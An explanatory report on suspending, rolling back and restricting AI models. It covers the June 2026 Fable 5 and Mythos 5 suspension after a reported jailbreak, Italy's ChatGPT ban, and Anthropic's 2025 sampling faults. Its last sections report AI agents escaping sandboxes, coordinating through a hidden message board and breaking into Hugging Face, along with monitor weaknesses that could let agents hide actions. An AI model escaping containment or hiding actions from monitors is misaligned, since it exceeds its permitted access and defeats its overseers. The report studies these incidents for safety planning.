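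Claude Code also lets the user list up to three fallback models, which it tries in order if the main model is overloaded or unavailable. It shows a notice when it switches. The switch lasts for one turn, so the program tries the main model first on the next message. An invalid login, an unpaid bill or a usage limit doesn't trigger a switch, because those problems don't come from the model. When the program has to summarise a long conversation to make room, it won't switch to a fallback with a smaller context window, because that would cut off part of the text.

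Claude Code doesn't check the list at startup or show it on the status screen. A user who misspells a model's name may learn of the mistake only when the main model becomes unavailable.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

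The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, so blocking foreign countries would have left foreign nationals in the United States with access. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

A rule about companies is easier to apply because Anthropic can check their registration and ownership before a fixed date, whereas it couldn't check the nationality of millions of users on a Friday evening. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic bars organisations that are registered or headquartered in an unsupported country such as Russia, or whose controlling owners come from one, according to CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все. Claude перекрывает доступ к ИИ для компаний* (2026). The rule also covers access through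 cloud platforms and resellers, and Anthropic calls it a clarification of existing rules.

Several public records cover that evening in detail. The outage-monitoring company IsDown kept copies of Anthropic's notice (IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and Amazon's (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding.

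| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | Willison's script gets its last answer |
| 9:59 pm | The script's next request fails |

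Willison's account lost access about four hours and 38 minutes after the order, and more than an hour after the public notice. Other accounts may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic hasn't explained the delay. It may have needed the time to read the order, decide how to comply and coordinate with its cloud partners.

The failed request returned a 404 ("not found") error with an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8. A person could do that in seconds, but a program would stop unless its developer had written it to handle the error or had configured a fallback. Anthropic didn't reroute requests from API customers like Willison, so for them the "move to Opus 4.8" was a suggestion.

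### The government's concern and Anthropic's objections

The order followed the Amazon researchers' report on how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to a repost titled *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted because another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security fears. The administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

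Anyone who fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would have had the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. An official who had just learned of one bypass couldn't easily tell whether attackers would extend it.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one, because every known safeguard is vulnerable to some narrow attack. It accepts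 that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the danger of the reported use or of what a more determined attacker could have done with the same technique. Anthropic's tests of weaker models are good evidence that the reported use added little danger, but they are less informative about a more determined attacker. Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, though nobody had found one by the time it restored the model.

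The suspension also stopped people from using the model for writing, analysis and ordinary programming, although it was meant to stop only one way of finding vulnerabilities. Quickly tightening the cyber filter would have restricted users less, but the order did not give Anthropic that option.

### Restoration

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress" after weeks of negotiation. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June.

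Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with the additional cyber classifier. It came back first on Anthropic's own products and somewhat later for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 12 July. After that, they would have to pay for it separately.

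Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse and that more coding tasks and basic biology questions were being blocked. The new classifier probably explains the blocked coding tasks, but the broad biology filter had been in place since launch.

### Documented effects on users

*Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an article on the technology site ServeTheHome, gives the clearest first-hand account of lost work. It reports that the suspension stopped a development project on which Fable 5 had been making solid progress, and that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the same work. The article describes only one project and gives no measurements, but it shows that a customer can have a working fallback model and still be unable to continue.

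The suspension also affected people who used Fable 5 through other companies' products. GitHub had offered the model in its programming assistant, Copilot, since launch day, but suspended it in every version of Copilot on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). The other Claude models in Copilot stayed available. Chat Thing, a service for building chatbots, had just added Fable 5 when it had to mark the model as temporarily unavailable (Chris, 2026).

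Few businesses can have depended heavily on Fable 5, which was three days old. GitHub was still rolling it out and had left it off by default for business customers. Suspending a model that customers had used for a year would probably break more software. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who could have used it. The company hasn't published how many requests failed or how many tasks were interrupted.

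Anthropic reported elevated errors on the fallback model, Opus 4.8, at 10:03 pm that night, four minutes after Willison's request failed. The errors lasted 12 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Users moving over from Fable 5 could have overloaded it, but the timing alone doesn't establish this, because Opus 4.8 had also produced elevated errors for 22 minutes on 8 June, the day before Fable 5's release (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026).

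On 16 June, with Fable 5 still suspended, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Anthropic would need to publish traffic figures before anyone could tell whether the suspension contributed to these failures.

Companies with something to sell also wrote about the suspension, not always accurately. In *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, tokenmixai counts four days between release and suspension, but Anthropic's dates are three days apart. ServeTheHome, which reviews servers, concludes that businesses should consider running AI on their own hardware for critical work. That is reasonable advice for some businesses, but ServeTheHome bases it on one interrupted project, and a model small enough to run locally might be less accurate than the Opus models that had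 already disappointed its writer.

### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT in 2023

Researchers have measured the effects of ChatGPT's earlier suspension in Italy in more detail. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy because it objected to how the company had collected personal data for training and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age confirmation.

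The Italian order applied only to users in Italy, so OpenAI could comply by blocking access from that country. Users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days. For example, if output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in the other countries, the method would attribute a fall of six percentage points to Italy's ChatGPT ban. This removes influences common to all the countries, but not the effect of another event that affected only Italy that week.

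Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They also studied Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match Italy's record before the ban, and found that the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly. They concluded that people quickly found ways around the block but lost working time doing so.

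The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reaches a different result. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quantity and quality of their daily output. Less experienced developers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced developers became less productive on routine tasks. This may be because beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT, while experienced developers had used it for work they could check easily.

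The 50% figure calls for particular caution because it averages developers who used ChatGPT with those who didn't. If half of them had used it and the ban didn't affect the rest, the users' output would have had to fall to zero to produce that average. The larger study is more reliable, though its results for separate groups could also be partly due to chance.

Neither version is a good guide to what a suspension would do now. In 2023, developers mostly copied code from a chat window, but some businesses now run agents that work for hours without supervision. Italian users could also reach ChatGPT through a VPN, but a VPN wouldn't have helped anyone reach Fable 5 because Anthropic had disabled it worldwide.

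### Rehearsing a suspension

Ordinary retirements give customers some practice in changing models. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that it would retire six models from Copilot, and suggested at least one replacement for each. It gave 11 days' notice before retiring a faster version of Opus 4.6, and warned that administrators at large companies might have to enable the replacement first (GitHub, *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)*, 2026). If a model were suspended suddenly, staff at a company that hadn't enabled the recommended replacement couldn't switch to it.

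A developer can make a suspension drill more realistic by temporarily withdrawing the model from customers who agree to take part. They might agree to a week without being told the hour. During the drill, the developer answers their requests with the same error it would use in a real suspension. Each customer records which programs switched to another model, how long the others were down, and whether half-finished tasks could continue. Any customer should be able to end the drill immediately.

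In a hypothetical example, a company sends a model 1,000 tasks a day through three programs. The model completes 90% of them, and its fallback would complete 80%.

| Program | Tasks a day | Completed normally | Completed in the drill | Completed after repairs to the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an alias | 500 | 450 | 400 | 400 |
| Has a fallback with a misspelt name | 300 | 270 | 0 | 240 |
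| Has no fallback | 200 | 180 | 0 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 400 | 800 |

The company loses 500 completed tasks during the full-day drill. The weaker model accounts for only 100 of them, and the other 400 are due to settings that the company can repair in an afternoon. An hour-long drill would reveal the same mistakes with far fewer lost tasks.

Customers should also test the fallback on their own tasks before the drill, using the same paired comparison that developers use in replay tests. ServeTheHome couldn't have learned from a published benchmark how Opus 4.8 would perform on its project. The tests should include long, half-finished sessions as well as new ones. Greenberg Traurig adds that a company may need to check its contracts, data rules and validation procedures before sending work to another model, which is easier to do before an emergency.

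The developer needs a list of customers for whom an interruption could endanger people, similar to O'Brien and colleagues' tiers. For each customer, the list should record what the model does, how long the customer can manage without it, which fallback the customer has tested, and whom to call outside business hours. These customers can rehearse the switch to the fallback on a copy of their system, so that a failure doesn't affect a patient or a power grid.

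A list of customers to exempt from a suspension can't guarantee them continued access. The June order made no exception for the trusted partners who used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, and the first of them waited two weeks to get it back. Every customer on the list therefore needs a fallback in case the developer isn't allowed to exempt them.

A drill with a few customers is also a poor test of whether the fallback model would be overloaded. Suppose the suspended model carries 30% of the developer's traffic and the fallback carries 40%. If all the suspended model's traffic moves to the fallback, the fallback's load rises by 75%. If the drill moves only 5% of that traffic, the load rises by less than 4%. The developer can simulate the rest with artificial requests, but these won't reproduce the extra load from people repeatedly pressing "retry".

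Customers who volunteer are probably better prepared than those who don't, so their results will overstate how well the whole customer base would cope. They also know that the model will return within hours. In a 19-day suspension, some customers would move to a competitor, and people doing the work by hand would tire. If one order or one jailbreak affected several models, the tested fallback might become unavailable along with the main model. To rehearse for that, a customer would have to use another company's model or no AI at all.

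## Completing the rollback and lifting the restriction

Rolling back to an earlier model and lifting the restriction on the faulty one are separate changes, and a developer can make them in either order. The developer has usually tested the restriction only on the faulty model, and the earlier model only without the restriction. If the rollback comes first, users get the earlier model with the restriction still active, a combination that may be untested.

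### Four combinations of model and restriction

Suppose a developer has used the system prompt to instruct a flattering model not to praise users without good reason. The table gives invented rates of flattering answers and of needlessly curt ones, such as a reply that offers a grieving person only practical steps.

| | Line on | Line off |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | 10% flattering, 4% curt | 30% flattering, 2% curt |
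| Earlier model | 2% flattering, 15% curt | 3% flattering, 2% curt |

The developer wrote the line to counter a strong tendency to praise. The earlier model has little of that tendency, so the line mostly removes ordinary warmth. It reduces flattery by one percentage point and raises curtness by 13 points. Tests on the faulty model wouldn't have predicted this rise in curtness, because the line raised it by only two points on that model.

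With the line on, 17% of the earlier model's answers have one of the two problems, compared with 14% of the faulty model's. Staff who tracked only total complaints might conclude that the rollback had failed.

If the developer removes the line too soon, some users get the faulty model without it, which is the worst combination. GPT-4o's rollback took about 24 hours, and during a changeover like that some requests still reach the faulty model. If traffic moves from one model to the other at a steady rate, each handles half of it on average. If a flattering answer causes five units of harm and a curt one causes one, the faulty model causes 54 units per 100 answers with the line and 152 without it. The earlier model causes 25 with the line and 17 without it.

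| When the developer removes the line | Faulty model | Earlier model | Average harm per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the rollback | 152 | 17 | 84.5 |
| At the end of the rollback | 54 | 25 | 39.5 |
| For each request that goes to the earlier model | 54 | 17 | 35.5 |

The last option does the least harm, but it works only if the system knows which model will answer before it assembles the prompt. Keeping the line until the rollback is complete is simpler and nearly as good. It also protects users if the rollback fails and the developer has to send traffic back to the faulty model.

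Other restrictions can interact with a rollback. A filter tuned on the newer model's answers may flag harmless phrases that the earlier model uses more often. Disabling a search tool may affect the earlier model's answers more if its training data covers fewer recent events. While preparing the rollback, engineers can check for these problems by replaying the same recorded requests on the earlier model with the restriction on and then off.

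### Compatibility with the earlier version

A rollback changes the model but leaves the faulty model's text in existing conversations. If someone returns to a conversation in which the faulty model called their business plan brilliant, the earlier model will read that praise as part of its input and may continue in the same tone. The replay should therefore include conversations that began on the faulty model, especially long ones, which may not fit the earlier model's context window.

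Routing affects how soon a conversation reaches the earlier model. In 2025, Anthropic described its routing as "sticky", meaning that the server that handled one request would probably handle the follow-ups too. During a rollback, sticky routing prevents a conversation from alternating between two models. But it can keep people with long conversations on the faulty model after everyone else has left it, so the developer may need to set a deadline for moving those conversations.

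After the rollback, a cache of finished answers may still return the faulty model's answers, so the developer has to clear it. A cache of processed conversations is valid only for the weights that produced it, so the earlier model has to process each conversation again. Removing a line from the system prompt has a similar effect, because everything after that line has to be processed again. If the developer makes the rollback and the prompt change a day apart, the servers do this extra work twice, and each change could slow the service for a while.

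Some products also keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that the model reads in later conversations. A faulty model may have saved "has an exceptional talent for investing" as a fact. Deleting every note saved while that model was in use would remove the flattery, but also notes about allergies and other useful details. If the system records which model wrote each note, the developer can review only the notes the faulty model wrote. The earlier version may also be unable to read notes saved in a newer format.

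Customers may have made their own corrections during the incident. A company whose chatbot had become too flattering might have told it to be more critical. After the rollback, that instruction would have the same effect as the developer's line, but the developer couldn't remove it. Customers therefore need to know when each change will happen, and ideally they should be able to test the earlier version first.

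Users may need to adjust their settings after a repair. When Anthropic corrected a sampling fault in September 2025, it warned that the set of words its models could choose from might differ slightly, and that in rare cases customers might benefit from choosing a new top-p threshold.

### How a workaround hid a sampling fault

A workaround for a different problem had hidden that sampling fault for months. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that its models, when running on Google's TPU chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose that token. They added code to work around this.

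They later traced it to a mismatch in numerical precision. The models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could produce different results, and the most probable token could be excluded.

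In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. (Its post-mortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date.) The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround.

This exposed a fault that the workaround had accidentally hidden. The fault was in another operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly by tolerating small errors among the unlikely ones. For some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and some model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results.

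The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Two other faults overlapped with it. One, which began on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share was 0.8% at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The other was the configuration error that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers.

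| Fault | Start | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | New routing rule from 4 September |
| Stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Configuration rolled back on 2 September |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Code rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

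For about a week, Sonnet 4 had two of these faults and possibly all three. As with the later Claude Code changes, the mixed complaints looked like random variation. When they surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the load balancing change. Rolling back the configuration on 2 September could not have ended the complaints about Sonnet 4, because the routing fault remained. When faults overlap, a rollback that fixes one of them can therefore appear to have failed.

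Anthropic's usual benchmarks and canary releases had also missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and says it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

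Anthropic never reproduced the sampling fault on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back that model's code too as a precaution. To fix the fault permanently, it switched to an exact version of top-k. The engineers had used the approximate version for speed, but found during the investigation that the exact one was no longer much slower.

An interim restriction can hide a cause just as the December workaround did, although that workaround was a code patch and didn't restrict users. If a prompt line suppresses flattery, engineers see few flattering answers and have little reason to keep looking for the cause. The line may also suppress a fault that nobody has noticed, which will appear when the developer removes the line.

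Anthropic fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround in the same rewrite. If it had waited a week after the fix to remove the workaround, new complaints would have been easier to trace to the removal. Testing with the workaround on and off might have revealed the fault earlier, but only if the tests had included batch sizes that triggered it.

### Conditions for lifting a restriction

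A developer can reduce such surprises by writing exit conditions when it imposes a restriction. The table applies six conditions to the invented prompt line.

| Exit condition | Example for the line against flattery |
|---|---|
| Cause identified | Engineers can reproduce the flattery with the newer weights but not with the earlier ones |
| Replay passed | Without the line, the earlier model flatters no more often than it did before the faulty update |
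| Side effects measured | Staff know how many answers the line makes needlessly curt |
| Staged return | The developer removes the line for 5% of users, then half, then everyone |
| Named decision-maker | One manager, or a named deputy, approves each stage |
| Expiry date | The line lapses after seven days unless the manager renews it |

How much the developer needs to know about the cause depends on how it corrects the fault. For a rollback, it may be enough to show that the earlier version doesn't have the fault, as long as the investigation continues. The developer needs to understand the cause better if it repairs the model instead, because engineers who misunderstand the cause may repair the wrong thing.

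The replay should match what users will get after the restriction ends. OpenAI replayed past failures of its long-horizon model with new safeguards added, which was appropriate because the safeguards were going to stay. The flattery line is temporary, so a replay that includes it would show little about whether the developer can remove it.

Measuring side effects shows the decision-maker how much each extra day of the restriction harms users. It also helps with the staged return, because curt answers should become less common in the group that no longer has the line. If they don't, the line may not have caused them, or a saved session or a customer's own instruction may be having the same effect.

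The developer should also keep watching for problems after the last stage. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had deployed a mitigation for each of the three faults by 12 September and saw no continuing problems, but it kept the incident open until 17 September. The new routing rule was not due to finish reaching Amazon's cloud service until the next day, although the routing fault had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

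Many employees can have the authority to impose a restriction, since delay is dangerous and a mistaken restriction can usually be reversed, but fewer should be able to lift one. In its technical report on an attack by its own AI agents in July 2026, OpenAI says it will clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, impose containment and approve restoration.

An expiry date forces somebody to review the restriction, but letting it end automatically is safe only for mild faults. If the manager misses the date for a filter against help with biological weapons, the filter should stay on and someone more senior should review it.

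### Lifting too early and leaving a limit in place

In the flattery example, leaving the line on a sound earlier model adds eight units of harm per 100 answers. Removing it while the fault remains adds 98. The fault might remain because some servers still run the newer model, or because the earlier model has the same problem. If *p* is the chance that the fault remains, removing the line does less expected harm when

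98*p* < 8(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is below about 7.5%. The developer therefore doesn't need to be certain, but it does need good evidence.

The balance changes if one mistake lasts much longer than the other. On a service that gives 100 answers an hour, removing the line too early and restoring it six hours later would add 588 units. Leaving it on for an unnecessary 30 days would add 5,760, nearly ten times as much. Staff will probably notice the early removal because the original complaints return. A forgotten limit produces fewer new complaints as users get used to it or leave, and customers may build their software around it. But some limits should last for months because they guard against far worse harm than flattery. Anthropic kept its broad biology filter on Fable 5 for about two months before narrowing it.

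The July 2026 attack involving OpenAI came after the company resumed testing too early. It had been evaluating how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents being tested were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they had learned to exchange messages and reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their activity caused the server to fail on 4 July. The security team blocked one known attack route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed.

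By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In late May, another OpenAI team had seen agents sending each other messages and using the internet when they weren't allowed to, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The rebuilt server worked, but OpenAI didn't yet know why it had failed. Requiring OpenAI to find the cause before lifting the restriction might have delayed the evaluations long enough for the two teams to compare what they knew.

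### OpenAI's staged return to tool-using research

OpenAI was more cautious after it discovered the attack, and paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

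OpenAI now required monitoring for any reinforcement learning or evaluation with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a forthcoming model with stronger hacking abilities, OpenAI required its strictest security controls and monitoring of all tool use. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. If staff received a top-priority alert and couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false positive, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

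Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which made sense because that research can help show whether other work is safe to resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run for longer.

On 26 August, OpenAI reported that some research workloads were "slowly resuming". It restarted the large training run two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It hasn't published how many workloads were at each stage, which tests each one had to pass, or how often resumed workloads had to stop again.

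The new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents attack the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October. It had also tested its defences before the August restart, so passing such a test once is weak evidence that no escape route remains.

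On 28 September, while training was paused, OpenAI proposed a broader exit condition. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doesn't claim that its own documents are that rigorous yet.

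The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when OpenAI described the restart of training.

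All of these pauses concerned internal research, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the summer pause. OpenAI says the July attack did not affect customer data or the function and availability of its products. Research settings also differ from customer service because models in development may not have completed their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. The staged return is therefore a useful example of how to order the steps, but it can't show how customers would cope with a similar pause.

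Some of the monitoring later reached customers. OpenAI planned to release Astra with a monitor similar to the internal one, and warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If it interrupts a task sent through the API, the task stops and the customer's software has to handle the interruption.
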